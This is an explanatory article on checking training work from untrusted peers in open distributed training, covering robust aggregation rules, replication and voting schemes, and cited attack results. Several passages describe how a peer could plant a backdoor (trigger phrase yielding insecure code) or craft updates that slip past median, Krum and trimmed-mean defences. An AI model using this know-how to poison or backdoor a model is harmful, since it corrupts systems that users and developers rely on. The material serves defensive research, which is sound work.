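# Checking training work contributed by strangers: repeated computation, comparison of results and poisoned updates

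## What has to be checked when strangers contribute training work?

Training a neural network means adjusting its parameters, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine how it turns an input into an output. A training program feeds the model a batch of data, measures the error as a single number called the loss, and computes the gradient, a vector that gives how to change each parameter to lower the loss on that batch. The program adjusts the parameters slightly, then repeats the process with the next batch, many thousands of times. One machine is far too slow to train a large model, so developers spread the work over many machines, normally inside a data centre that one company owns or rents.

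Some projects spread training over the internet. In an open, or permissionless, network, anyone may join the training run without approval. The organisers have never met the participants who contribute training work, called peers, or seen their machines. Some peers will send wrong results, by accident or on purpose, and those results go into the shared model. The organisers can check the work in several ways, which differ a good deal in the resources they require and in what passing the check establishes.

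### One round of shared training

A round starts with every peer holding the same copy of the model. Each peer computes a gradient on a batch of training data. Sending a full gradient after every batch would overload a home internet connection, so in many projects a peer first trains its own copy for several steps and then sends a pseudo-gradient, which is the shared model minus the peer's trained copy. In *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), each peer took 30 such steps per round. A peer's update is the gradient or pseudo-gradient it submits.

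Most of the same group had written down the general rule a year earlier. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, give it as

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \alpha \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \Delta_k$$

Here $\theta_{t-1}$ and $\theta_t$ are lists of all the model's parameters before and after round $t$. There are $K$ peers, and $\Delta_k$ is the update from peer $k$. The weight $w_k$ sets how much that update counts. It is $1/K$ for every peer in a plain average and zero for a peer whose update the network throws out. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of the step.

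Suppose a model has a single parameter, now at 1.00. Two peers train their copies and end up at 0.90 and 0.94, so they send the differences, 0.10 and 0.06. The average is 0.08, and with $\alpha = 1$ the shared parameter moves to 0.92, halfway between the two copies. If the second peer had sent 5.00 without training anything, the average would have been 2.55 and the parameter would have moved to −1.55. An update of 5.00 looks odd, but a made-up 0.07 would not, and nothing in an update shows how the peer arrived at it.

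The averaging also has to be checked. *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues, 2022) describes a protocol with no central server, in which each peer averages one slice of the update vector for all the others. A malicious peer can therefore compute a correct gradient and then return a false average for its slice.

### Whole copies and single stages

The round above uses data parallelism, in which every peer holds the whole model and works on different data. A model with many billions of parameters does not fit on a consumer graphics card, so the alternative is pipeline parallelism, which splits the model by layers and gives each peer one stage.

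In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model this way over 40 days, in seven stages, with 330 contributed machines that came and went. A routing program sends a piece of text to a peer in the first stage and gets back activations, the intermediate values computed by that stage. It sends these to a peer in the second stage, and so on until the last stage computes the loss. It then passes activation gradients (how the loss would respond to a change in each activation) back through the same peers in reverse order, and each peer uses them to compute the parameter gradients for its own layers.

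This changes what a checker has to look at. Under data parallelism, the updates arrive side by side and all estimate roughly the same thing, so a checker can compare them with one another. In a pipeline, one peer's output is the next peer's input. *SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) points out that an error from an early stage may grow as it passes through the model and cross a detection threshold only several stages later, where an honest peer gets the blame. In Agora, parameter gradients also never leave the peer that computed them, and peers in the same stage keep their weights similar by averaging a rotating 5% of them every 20 steps. Their copies differ slightly between averages, so repeating a peer's work exactly would require that particular peer's weights.

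### What a data centre takes for granted

Machines fail in data centres too. Avraham and colleagues cite Meta's training run for Llama 3 405B, which had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. But the operator owns those machines, knows their type, tests them and can swap a bad one for a spare. In a whitelisted run, the organisers don't own the hardware, but they approve each participant, so they know who owns it, can require a certain kind and can hold the owner to a contract. In their Covenant-72B report, Lidin and colleagues class two earlier internet-scale runs as whitelisted, the 10-billion-parameter INTELLECT-1 and the 40-billion-parameter Psyche Consilience. The roadmap in Nous Research's *Democratizing AI*, which describes the Psyche network, also starts with a permissioned test network and moves to a fully decentralised one later.

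In an open network, participants' identities and hardware are unknown, and there is no contract to enforce. Gauntlet, the scoring and payment system that Lidin and colleagues built in 2025, ran with no control over who registered or what machine they used, and it paid participants in tokens. Expelling a cheat from such a network achieves little if the cheat can immediately open a new account. In place of a contract, some networks require a stake, a deposit that participants lose if they are caught cheating. Bittensor, the blockchain under Gauntlet, requires one from validators, the participants who check or score the work of peers.

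In practice, a training run can be partly open. Anyone could apply to join the Agora run, but a central service, the Authorizer, could screen applicants for memory, bandwidth and latency, and it verified that they ran an unmodified copy of the client software before issuing them a signed credential. The operator ran the first and last stages itself and did all the averaging on its own machines. Checking a contributor's software at admission still gave the operator much weaker assurance than owning the computer would have. Avraham and colleagues concede that once a contributed machine had joined, there was no privileged channel for confirming that it was doing its work.

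### How contributed work goes wrong

Faulty hardware can spoil a contributor's work without any bad intent, and the errors can be hard to detect. In silent data corruption, a chip returns a wrong result without any error signal. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) paired 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests with healthy ones and trained identical models on both machines in each pair. Within a single step, the corruption changed the gradient by at most about 5% of its size. The pretraining loss stayed much the same, but the weights drifted away from those on the healthy machine. In fine-tuning, some machines produced loss spikes that in a few cases ruined the model. Some of the faulty machines had at first passed the provider's tests, which nobody runs on a stranger's gaming PC, and began to fail after use in training.

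The size of an error is also a poor guide to the harm it does. *TrainSDC* (2026) distinguishes corrupted values that fade during training from those that bias later updates and leave lasting damage. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) tested models of up to 1.3 billion parameters and found that recomputing the latest step after a suspicious update can limit the damage. This requires someone who is able to recompute the step.

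A stale model copy is also usually accidental. A newcomer to the Agora run downloaded a saved checkpoint, but the others kept training during the download. Averaging in the old weights would have set back the whole stage. So a newcomer more than three steps behind contributed nothing to the average for 500 steps. It spent the first 400 absorbing the others' averages and the last 100 processing real data.

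When contributors are paid, some will try to collect the payment without doing the work. The crudest way is to skip the computation. Dolatabadi and colleagues include in their list of attacks a peer that returns a constant vector, such as all zeros, instead of the activations it was supposed to compute. A subtler way is to copy another peer's work. In Gauntlet, every peer can read the others' pseudo-gradients, so a lazy peer can take a good one and post it as its own before the submission window closes. A test of the update's quality will not catch this, because the copied update is good.

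A saboteur wants the run to fail. Lidin and colleagues give the example of a pseudo-gradient so large that including it even once disrupts the aggregation. A peer who plants a backdoor wants the run to succeed, but with a hidden behavior added to the model. The peer might train its copy honestly on the assigned text but mix in a few hundred examples in which an unusual phrase, the trigger, precedes a request for code and the answer contains a security hole. The finished model then behaves normally for everyone who never types the phrase.

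One party may also control many accounts, known as Sybil identities. In the simplest case, one person registers ten times, uploads the same pseudo-gradient from each account and collects ten payments. More seriously, an attacker can use the accounts to undermine the checks themselves. Gorbunov and colleagues assume that fewer than half of the peers are Byzantine, meaning that they may deviate from the protocol in any way, by accident or on purpose. Dolatabadi and colleagues assume the same for each pipeline stage. If accounts are free, a single attacker can become the majority.

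### Three claims that a check may support

When an update passes a check, the result may be evidence that the peer computed the work as prescribed, that the update helps the model, or that it carries no hidden harm. People easily confuse these three claims, but one can be true while another is false, even in ordinary circumstances.

Suppose a peer is told to train for 30 steps on an assigned portion of web text, and does so. If somebody has planted trigger examples in that portion (data poisoning), the update adds a backdoor to the model, even though the peer did the prescribed work and the loss on ordinary text falls. If the portion is garbled text, the peer has again done the prescribed work, but the model gains nothing. If the peer instead trains on twice as much good text as it was told to, its update probably helps more than the prescribed one would have, but a validator who repeats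 the prescribed computation will find a mismatch. If that extra text contains the trigger examples, the update can be both useful and harmful. A peer that sends zeros has done no work and doesn't improve the model, but it hasn't hidden anything in the model either.

Contributed work can be done correctly without being useful. Tom's Hardware's *Startups want to rent your idle gaming PC for AI tasks* mentions a preprint about Pearl, a blockchain marketed as turning cryptocurrency mining into AI work. The preprint claims that the network ran the equivalent of 320,000 graphics cards on random matrix arithmetic and produced no useful AI computation. Pearl doesn't train a shared model, but a proof that its cards had multiplied their matrices correctly would not have shown whether the work was useful.

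Designers of open networks therefore have to decide which claim to check. Gorbunov and colleagues chose the first, so a peer in their protocol must return exactly the gradient that the rules specify. In Gauntlet, Lidin and colleagues instead score the effect on the loss, because they wanted peers to be free to improve on the training recipe. The third claim is the hardest to check with either approach. Liu and Sharma (2026) make a related point in *Training Witnesses* about methods that infer from a model's behaviour which data it was trained on: evidence that the declared data was used does not rule out undeclared poison alongside it.

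### What it takes to repeat a computation

The most direct test of the first claim is re-execution, which means running the peer's computation again and seeing whether the result matches. Liu and Sharma write one training step as

$$f(\theta_i, s_i, d_i) = (\theta_{i+1}, s_{i+1})$$

where $\theta_i$ stands for the parameters, $d_i$ for the batch of data and $s_i$ for the optimizer state, the running averages that a training program carries from one step to the next. Whoever has all three inputs and the program $f$ can repeat the step. If any one of them is missing, they cannot.

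The choice of batch is normally random, but a computer generates random numbers from a formula, and the same starting value, or seed, always yields the same sequence. Gorbunov and colleagues make the seeds public. After each step, the peers jointly generate a random number that none of them can predict or influence. That number and a peer's index determine the peer's seed for the next step. Everybody can then work out which examples each peer should have used, and no peer can choose a batch that suits it.

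A checking scheme must also stop a peer from replacing its gradient once it learns it will be checked. A hash function turns any file into a short string of fixed length. The same file always gives the same string, and nobody can feasibly find two files that share one. A peer can therefore commit to its gradient by publishing the hash before anyone checks it, since a different gradient would not match. In the protocol of Gorbunov and colleagues, the peers broadcast their hashes before a shared random draw decides who checks whom. A cheating peer cannot know in advance which steps will go unchecked, and by the time it learns of a check, it is too late to substitute honest work. If a validator accuses a peer, all the others recompute the disputed gradient and compare it with the published hash. They ban the accuser if the gradient was correct.

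A commitment on its own proves very little, since a wrong result can be hashed too. Comparing commitments requires bitwise reproducibility, meaning that honest machines get identical bits, because a difference in the last digit of one number produces an entirely different hash. Ma and colleagues had this property among their healthy machines, where the same compiler fixed the order of every operation. Strangers using different graphics cards do not get it automatically.

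All of this also requires public data. Gorbunov and colleagues assume that every peer can read the entire training set. Otherwise the scheme fails at the first accusation, because nobody else can recompute the gradient. A hospital that trained on its patients' records could publish a hash of each batch, but others could not use the hash to repeat the training step. Private data also weakens the other checks. When peers hold different kinds of data, their honest updates differ, so an unusual update is weaker evidence of cheating. Gorbunov and colleagues cite a 2020 proof by He and colleagues that no method can guarantee an arbitrarily accurate solution under those conditions if Byzantine peers are present.

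When the training data is private, the remaining options are a cryptographic proof of the training or evidence about the result. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, judge that proving the full training process takes too much computation to be practical for large language models. In their method, the trainer commits to the finished model and proves how well it scores on a set of text sequences, without revealing the weights or the training data. Proving the operations they covered took 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model. The proving time does not depend on the number of training steps, because the proof does not cover those steps.

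## How much damage can one bad update do, and does robust averaging contain it?

Suppose five peers each send an update for a single parameter. Four are honest and send 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.0, and the fifth sends −100. The plain average is −19.2, so the shared parameter moves far in the wrong direction, although four of the five peers nearly agree.

An attacker who can see the other updates can also choose exactly where the average lands. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that a single Byzantine peer can force the average of $n$ updates to equal any vector $U$. If the other peers send $V_1$ to $V_{n-1}$, the attacker sends

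$$V_n = nU - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} V_i$$

To bring the five-peer average to −1, for instance, the attacker would send −9. Giving the peers fixed weights doesn't help, because the attacker can scale up its update to offset a small weight. A weight of zero would stop the attack, but the server would have to know which peer is the attacker.

Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that limits how far outliers can pull the result.

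### Four rules for combining updates

The coordinate-wise median treats each parameter separately. For parameter $k$, the server sorts the values that the $n$ peers sent and keeps the middle one:

$$g_k = \mathrm{median}(x_k^1, \dots, x_k^n)$$

In the example this gives 1.0. As long as fewer than half of the peers are bad, the middle value must lie within the range of the honest peers' values.

The trimmed mean removes the largest and smallest values for each parameter and averages the rest:

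$$g_k = \frac{1}{(1-2\beta)n} \sum_{x \in U_k} x$$

Here $\beta$ is the fraction of values that the server cuts at each end, and $U_k$ is the set of values left over. With $\beta = 0.2$, the server drops −100 and 1.1 and averages the other three to 0.97. $\beta$ must be below one half and at least as large as the share of bad peers, so the server needs an upper limit on that share in advance, which the median doesn't require.

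Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed the median and the trimmed mean and tested them on a simple classifier of handwritten digits, with the training images spread over 40 machines. On two of the machines (5%), they swapped the labels, so that 0 became 9, 1 became 8 and so on. Although those machines computed their gradients normally and sent values of moderate size, the classifier's accuracy under plain averaging fell from 88.0% to 76.8%. It was 87.2% with the median and 86.9% with the trimmed mean.

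Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, looks at whole updates. The server prepares for some number $f$ of bad peers and gives each update $V_i$ the score

$$s(i) = \sum_{i \to j} \lVert V_i - V_j \rVert^2$$

which adds up the squared distances to its $n - f - 2$ closest neighbours. It then uses the update with the lowest score and discards the others. In the example, with $f = 1$, each value has two neighbours to consider. Both copies of 1.0 score 0.01, while 0.9 and 1.1 score 0.02 and −100 scores more than 20,000. Krum therefore returns 1.0.

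Krum scores each update only by its distance to close neighbours, to stop attackers from colluding. If the server picked the update with the smallest total distance to all the others, one attacker could send a huge value to shift the group's centre, and a second could get its update selected by sending a value at the new centre. Krum's original guarantee requires $2f + 2 < n$, so five peers can include one bad one. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) and *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) both adapt the rule slightly so that it tolerates any $f$ below $n/2$. Krum requires a lot of computation in large groups because the server compares every pair of updates, and it discards the work of every peer but one. Blanchard and colleagues also describe repeating the selection to use several updates.

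CenteredClip comes from Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*. It keeps every update but limits how hard each can pull. The server starts from an estimate $v_0$ of the right answer and repeats

$$v_{l+1} = v_l + \frac{c_1 + \dots + c_n}{n}, \qquad c_i = \min\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\lVert x_i - v_l \rVert}\right)(x_i - v_l)$$

The difference $x_i - v_l$ says which way peer $i$ pulls and how strongly. If it is longer than the clipping radius $\tau$, the rule shortens it to $\tau$ and keeps its direction. With a radius of 1 and a starting estimate of 0, the five values give:

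| Pass | Estimate before | Differences after clipping | Their average | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.0, 1.0, 0.9, 1.0, −1.0 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.42, 0.52, 0.32, 0.42, −1.0 | 0.136 | 0.716 |
| 3 | 0.716 | 0.284, 0.384, 0.184, 0.284, −1.0 | 0.027 | 0.743 |

Further passes bring the estimate closer to 0.75, where the four honest peers pull it up by 0.25, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.25. These add up to 1 and exactly balance the attacker's downward pull. The result would be the same if the attacker had sent minus one million. With a radius of 0.1, the estimate would settle closer to the honest average, at about 0.97, but the rule would also clip the honest peer's update of 1.1. In real training, the server starts from the previous round's result, and Karimireddy and colleagues found that one pass was often enough.

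Their proof covers up to 10% of bad peers, so the example, with one in five, lies outside it. If $\delta$ is the share of bad peers, $\bar{x}$ the honest average and $\rho^2$ a bound on the expected squared distance between two honest updates, then after $l$ passes

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert v_l - \bar{x} \rVert^2 \le (9.7\delta)^l \cdot 3\,\mathbb{E}\lVert v_0 - \bar{x} \rVert^2 + 4000\,\delta\rho^2$$

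The first term measures the effect of a poor starting estimate and shrinks with each pass only if $9.7\delta$ is below 1, while the second term never shrinks. The constant of 4,000 was not optimized, so the formula is more useful for showing how the error depends on $\delta$ and $\rho$ than for predicting its size.

CenteredClip also lets the peers check whoever does the averaging, because the clipped differences add up to zero at the correct result. In the protocol of Gorbunov and colleagues, the peer that aggregates a slice of the update first commits to its result. The peers then draw a shared random direction, and each broadcasts the inner product of that direction with its own clipped difference, which is a single number. If these numbers don't add up to zero, somebody has cheated. This test doesn't require the peers to resend their full gradients.

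### Large models and uneven noise

The guarantees for these rules get weaker as the model grows. Roughly speaking, Yin and colleagues' theorem for the median applies only if there are more machines than parameters. Their own digit classifier had thousands of parameters and only 40 machines, so the theorem did not guarantee its good result. Their theorem for the trimmed mean has no such condition, but the error it allows grows in proportion to the number of parameters.

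*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) compares the two coordinate-wise rules with the best achievable result. If we know only that the variance of the honest gradients is at most $\sigma^2$ in any direction, the worst-case error of both rules is of order $\sigma\sqrt{\epsilon d}$, where $\epsilon$ is the share of bad peers and $d$ is the number of parameters. The best achievable error is of order $\sigma\sqrt{\epsilon}$, which is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{d}$. For a model with 72 billion parameters, like Covenant-72B, that factor is about 268,000. A guarantee this loose is of little use to an operator, though a real attack may do far less damage than the worst case.

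Rules with better guarantees used to be too slow, because their running time grew with the square of the number of parameters. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (2025) presents what it calls the first rule with both strong error bounds and a running time that grows almost linearly. In the paper's experiments, the rule neutralised many existing poisoning attacks and reduced accuracy only slightly when nobody attacked.

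Rules based on a central value can also fail when every peer is honest. Karimireddy and colleagues trained on handwritten digits in which one digit made up half of the images, a second digit a quarter, and so on. Each of 16 machines computed its gradient on one image at a time. Most gradients in any round came from the two common digits, and the median and Krum treated the rest as outliers. Accuracy stuck at 75%, the share of those two digits in the data. CenteredClip and the trimmed mean were not limited to 75%, since both kept some influence from the rare digits.

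Karimireddy and colleagues warn that gradient noise in language tasks is often heavy-tailed, with very large values much more common than in a bell curve. A batch of text in a rare language may produce an honest gradient that looks strange. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Sparse Softmax Regression* (2026) tested the median and trimmed mean on a far simpler model, with 10% or 20% of machines Byzantine. Training remained stable, but heavy-tailed noise and attacks both widened the gap between the result and a model fitted on all the data in one place.

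*Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing* (2026) tests a defence on Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.2 models with about 0.5 and 1.2 billion parameters. The models sort texts into four or ten topics, and the experiments run on one workstation. Pretraining a model with tens of billions of parameters on strangers' machines is much harder, so good results on topic sorting might not carry over.

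### Attacks within the honest spread

An attacker can be subtler than sending an update of −100. *Coded Robust Aggregation for Distributed Learning under Byzantine Attacks* (2025) reports that most of the leading rules guarantee that the distance between their result and the honest average is bounded by the largest deviation among the honest updates. The more the honest updates differ, the further an attacker can shift the result within that bound. In training they always differ somewhat, because each peer computes its gradient on a different batch.

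*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) showed how much harm false updates can do while staying within the normal spread of honest ones. The corrupt peers all shift their values in the same direction by an amount typical of that spread. Some honest updates fall further from the average by chance, so the rule may discard them and keep the false ones. The attackers can estimate the spread from their own data alone when all peers draw from the same source. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker would need to make large changes and see everyone else's data.

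Baruch and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with a small network that reached 59.6% accuracy without an attack. They split the work among 51 machines, corrupted about a fifth of them, and shifted each parameter by one standard deviation. The model lost 66% of its accuracy under Krum, 45% under the trimmed mean, and 52% under Bulyan, which applies Krum and then a trimmed mean. Plain averaging did best, with a loss of 28%. With only 5% of the machines corrupt, the model lost 33% under Krum.

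Plain averaging did better because it diluted the shift. If a fifth of the peers shift their updates by one standard deviation, the average moves by only 0.2 standard deviations. When Krum selects a false update, the model takes the full shift. A network still can't go back to plain averaging, since anyone could then send −100 again. The small-shift method can also plant a backdoor, as a later section explains.

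Another attack exploits the fact that a combined update can be close to the true gradient and still point the wrong way. The inner product of two vectors is positive if they point in broadly the same direction and negative if they point in broadly opposite directions. A training step lowers the loss, on average, only if the combined update has a positive inner product with the true gradient. *Fall of Empires* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) pointed out that limiting the distance between the two does not ensure this. Near the end of training the true gradient is close to zero, so even a small error can reverse the update's direction.

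They illustrate this with three honest values, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, whose average is 0.1, and two Byzantine values, −4 and −2. The median of the five is −0.1, which is within the honest range, as guaranteed, but has the wrong sign, so the update pushes the model toward higher loss. CenteredClip with a radius of 1 also gets the sign wrong, settling at about −0.57, though two Byzantine peers out of five is four times the share its proof allows. Large values with the wrong sign were effective against the median, and small ones were effective against Krum. On CIFAR-10 with 25 machines, the attack broke training under the median with 12 Byzantine machines and under Krum with 11, the largest numbers the two rules are supposed to tolerate. An attacker with two machines out of 25 would have much less power.

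### Memory helps, if identities last

A shift that the server can't tell from noise in one round becomes visible over many rounds, because the attack keeps pushing in the same direction while the noise varies. Rules that process each round separately, such as the median, trimmed mean and Krum, cannot use this difference. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that for any such rule there are training problems on which the error stays at least on the order of $\delta\sigma^2/\mu$, however long training lasts. Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the honest gradients and $\mu$ describes how sharply the loss curves around its minimum.

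Their remedy is momentum. Each peer sends a running average of its gradients in place of the latest one:

$$m_t = (1-\beta)\,g_t + \beta\,m_{t-1}$$

With $\beta = 0.9$ (unrelated to the trimming fraction), the running average covers roughly the last ten gradients, so the random differences between honest peers largely cancel and the variance falls by a factor of ten or more. A constant shift doesn't cancel, so it stands out against the smaller spread. In tests on CIFAR-10 with 25 machines, momentum generally improved every rule against both attacks. CenteredClip with momentum did best in almost all cases, and against the attack of Baruch and colleagues it nearly matched training without an attacker.

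Some harm remains even then. After $T$ rounds with $n$ peers, the bound on the average squared gradient, which would be zero at a perfect solution, is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{T}\left(\frac{1}{n} + \delta\right)}$$

Without bad peers, going from 10 peers to 1,000 makes this bound ten times smaller. If a tenth of the peers are bad at both sizes, the bound shrinks by less than a third. Running more rounds still lowers the bound when some peers are bad.

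The proof also requires the same peers to be bad throughout. If different peers can be bad each round, the lower bound applies to every method, with or without memory. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest that organisers register all participants in advance, perhaps with identification. An open network does not do this, so anyone with a bad history can return under a new account. Memory also has a drawback among registered peers whose behaviour changes. *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (2024) notes that a worker's earlier false updates can still affect what it contributes after it turns honest.

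### When peers hold different data

So far, the honest peers' updates have differed only by chance. If each peer holds a different kind of data, the updates also differ systematically. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, give the impossibility proof that Gorbunov and colleagues cite. A small example shows why no rule can avoid the problem. A server knows that at most one of its ten peers is bad. Nine send 0 and the tenth sends 10. The correct average is 1 if the tenth is honest and has unusual data, and 0 if it is an attacker. The server receives the same numbers in both cases and must give the same answer, which will be wrong by at least 0.5 in one of them.

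In general, malicious peers can keep the squared gradient at the final solution at or above the order of $\delta\zeta^2$, where $\zeta^2$ measures how much the honest peers' true gradients differ. Bigger batches and longer training don't lower this limit, since they remove only random noise.

An attacker can exploit these differences with what Karimireddy and colleagues call the mimic attack, in which all the Byzantine machines copy one honest machine and so give its data too much weight. The server can't filter out the copies as abnormal, because the original is a valid update. The researchers tested the attack on handwritten digits with 25 machines, five of them Byzantine. When all machines had similar data, accuracy stayed above 90% under every rule. When the honest machines held different digits, plain averaging still reached 92.7% and CenteredClip 91.5%, but the median fell to 64.3%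 and Krum to 37.3%.

Bucketing reduces the problem. The server shuffles the updates, averages them in small groups and applies the robust rule to the group averages, which differ less from one another than the individual updates do. With groups of two, the median recovered to 78.6% and Krum to 53.2%. However, one bad peer corrupts its whole group's average, so groups of two can double the share of bad inputs.

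There are two ways around the impossibility result. The first is to use a model large enough to fit every peer's data at once. Near the solution, all the honest gradients then approach zero together, so an attacker can hide less behind the differences between them. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that training can then reach the optimum, provided that the differences and the share of bad peers are small enough. The second is to draw every peer's data at random from the same full dataset, as Gorbunov and colleagues do. An open network can do this if the dataset is public, but it loses this protection if it lets peers choose their own data.

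### The attacker stays in the run

In the five-peer example, CenteredClip reduced the attacker's pull from 20.2 to 0.25, but the attacker can pull by the same amount again in every later round. None of the four rules identifies the attacker. The median may take one parameter from one peer and the next parameter from another, and Krum discards nearly all the honest updates along with the bad ones. If the server treated distance from the centre as proof of cheating, it would ban the peers with rare data first.

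Some methods try to remove suspect peers. Karimireddy and colleagues discuss one by Allen-Zhu and others that tracks peers over time. They object that removing a peer permanently is high-risk when the evidence is statistical, and that periodically clearing the list of suspects makes the outcome sensitive to how often it is cleared.

A peer that does no work also goes undetected if it sends something close to what the others are likely to send. Gorbunov and colleagues therefore use CenteredClip only to limit the damage in a single step, and have randomly chosen peers recompute the gradients of others to find out which peers caused it.

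## How does giving the same work to several machines expose a wrong result?

If two peers do exactly the same work, their answers should match, and a mismatch means that at least one of them made a mistake or cheated. Robust aggregation cannot prove that an update is wrong, because honest peers with different batches send different updates. Scientists who borrow computing time from the public have relied on comparing repeated work since the 2000s, and researchers later adapted the idea to gradients.

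### Voting in volunteer computing

In volunteer computing, people let research projects use their home computers. Most of these projects run on BOINC, a free software system from the University of California, Berkeley. Its lead developer, Anderson (2022), says in *A brief history of BOINC* that about 50 projects have used it, on millions of computers. Project organisers don't know who owns these machines and can't trust them.

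As Anderson explains in *BOINC* (2019), a project can send each task to two unrelated computers and accept the answer if their results agree. If they don't, the server sends a third copy, and continues until it has a quorum (the number of matching results that the project requires) or reaches a limit on copies. For instance, a cancer research task that World Community Grid issued in 2008 had a quorum of two and started with two copies. The project sent an extra copy for each one that came back faulty or not at all. If too many were faulty, it withdrew the task for inspection.

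Volunteers get credit only for results that pass this test, so faking a result usually earns nothing. The exception is a task that nearly always has the same answer. If almost none of the numbers in a search for primes are prime, a cheat can send "not prime" each time and usually match the honest result. Anderson proposes having the program also output intermediate values from the calculation.

Sending every task to two computers at least halves the capacity of the network. BOINC can recover most of the lost capacity through adaptive replication. For each computer and program version, the server counts how many results in a row have passed the comparison. Once the count exceeds a threshold, the server replicates only some of that computer's tasks, with a probability that falls towards zero as the count grows. The average number of copies per task then approaches one.

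The astronomy project MilkyWay@home described on its forum a variant that checks each computer at a rate equal to its recent error rate, but never below 10%. Without such a minimum, a malicious participant could work honestly until the checks had nearly stopped and then begin to cheat. Anderson maintains that adaptive replication can keep the share of wrong results low even with malicious volunteers. A low share may be good enough for a project with millions of separate tasks, but in training with plain averaging, a single bad update can ruin the shared model. A later section works out how many random checks are enough.

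### The arithmetic of agreement

If at most $f$ copies of a task can be wrong, $f+1$ copies are enough to detect an error and $2f+1$ are enough to correct it. Among $f+1$ copies, at least one is right, so a wrong answer cannot be unanimous. Among $2f+1$, at least $f+1$ are right, and they form a majority. With $f=1$, a disagreement between two copies shows that one is wrong, and a third copy shows which answer to keep.

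An open network cannot be sure how many copies of a given task will be wrong. At best it can estimate what share of its peers are bad, assign the copies at random and calculate how often the vote will fail. Suppose that 10% of peers collude, meaning that they coordinate their answers, and that they always return the same wrong one. Both copies in a pair go to colluders $0.1 \times 0.1 = 1\%$ of the time. A majority of three is wrong if at least two copies go to colluders, which happens $3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 2.8\%$ of the time. For any odd number of copies $r$ and share of colluders $\delta$, the probability of a wrong majority is

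$$P_r = \sum_{k=(r+1)/2}^{r} \binom{r}{k}\,\delta^k (1-\delta)^{r-k}$$

| Share of colluders | Two copies agree on a wrong answer | Majority of three is wrong | Majority of five is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.001% |
| 10% | 1% | 2.8% | 0.86% |
| 30% | 9% | 21.6% | 16.3% |
| 50% | 25% | 50% | 50% |

Repeating the work on several machines takes two, three or five times as much computing as doing it once. Extra copies help a great deal when colluders are rare but very little when they are common.

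If 10% of machines collude, the server accepts a wrong result 1% of the time with two copies, because both must be bad, and 2.8% of the time with three. But the two copies disagree 18% of the time, which leaves the server without an answer. BOINC adds a third copy only after a disagreement, which gives the same 2.8% failure rate as using three from the start (1% plus a tenth of the 18%) but requires an average of only 2.18 copies.

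All these figures assume independence, meaning that the chance of one copy going to a colluder doesn't depend on where the others went, and that honest machines don't make the same mistake. The second assumption can fail without any bad intent. A commenter on the Einstein@home forum pointed out that two people running the same broken version of the program could agree on a wrong result, which the project might then accept. Unrelated faults are much easier to catch than the table implies, because two machines would have to arrive at the same wrong answer by chance, which is extremely unlikely when the answer is a gradient with millions of numbers.

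### Three schemes for gradients

In *DRACO*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2018) applied the $2f+1$ rule to training. In the simpler of their two methods, a trusted server holds the data and divides the machines into groups of $2f+1$. Every machine in a group computes the gradient on the same examples. The server takes the majority answer from each group and adds up the results. If the cluster contains at most $f$ bad machines, they can't form a majority in any group, so the finished model is identical to one trained without an attacker. The model would still contain any backdoor planted in the server's data.

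Chen and colleagues proved that no scheme can guarantee exact recovery with fewer copies. If only $2f$ machines compute a gradient and $f$ of them return the same wrong value, the server receives two answers, each from half of the machines, and cannot tell which answer is correct.

Their second method arranges the gradients in a circle instead of using fixed groups. Each machine computes $2f+1$ neighbouring gradients and sends a single weighted sum. The machines work on different sets, so the server has no matching answers to vote on. Instead, it checks certain combinations of the submitted sums, which the weights make equal to zero if every machine is honest. If they are not zero, the server can work out which machines sent errors and recover the full gradient from the rest, much as error-correcting codes repair damaged data.

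The researchers tested both methods on 45 rented machines, of which one, three or five were bad. The bad machines multiplied their gradients by −100 or sent a large constant. DRACO trained successfully in every experiment. In some cases, training with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all updates, never reached the same accuracy.

Protecting against five bad machines requires eleven copies of each gradient. With ResNet-152, a large image classifier, computing time per step rose from 1.64 seconds without protection to 20.81 seconds with group voting. Total time per step only rose from about 30 to 68 seconds, because communication took up most of the unprotected step. The geometric median took about 254 seconds, mostly on the server. These experiments were run in 2018 on machines without graphics cards, so the proportions would be different today, but each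 gradient would still have to be computed eleven times.

DRACO's redundancy depends on the number of bad machines, not their share of the network. A network of 1,000 peers with 100 bad ones would need 201 copies of every gradient.

Rajput, Charles and colleagues (2019), in *DETOX*, gave up exact recovery to reduce the amount of repeated computation. Their server randomly assigns machines to small groups that stay the same throughout training. Each group votes, and if it has no majority, its vote counts as zero. The server divides the votes into larger sets and combines them in two steps, at least one of which uses a robust rule such as the median. Voting removes most of the bad gradients, and the robust rule limits the harm from those that remain.

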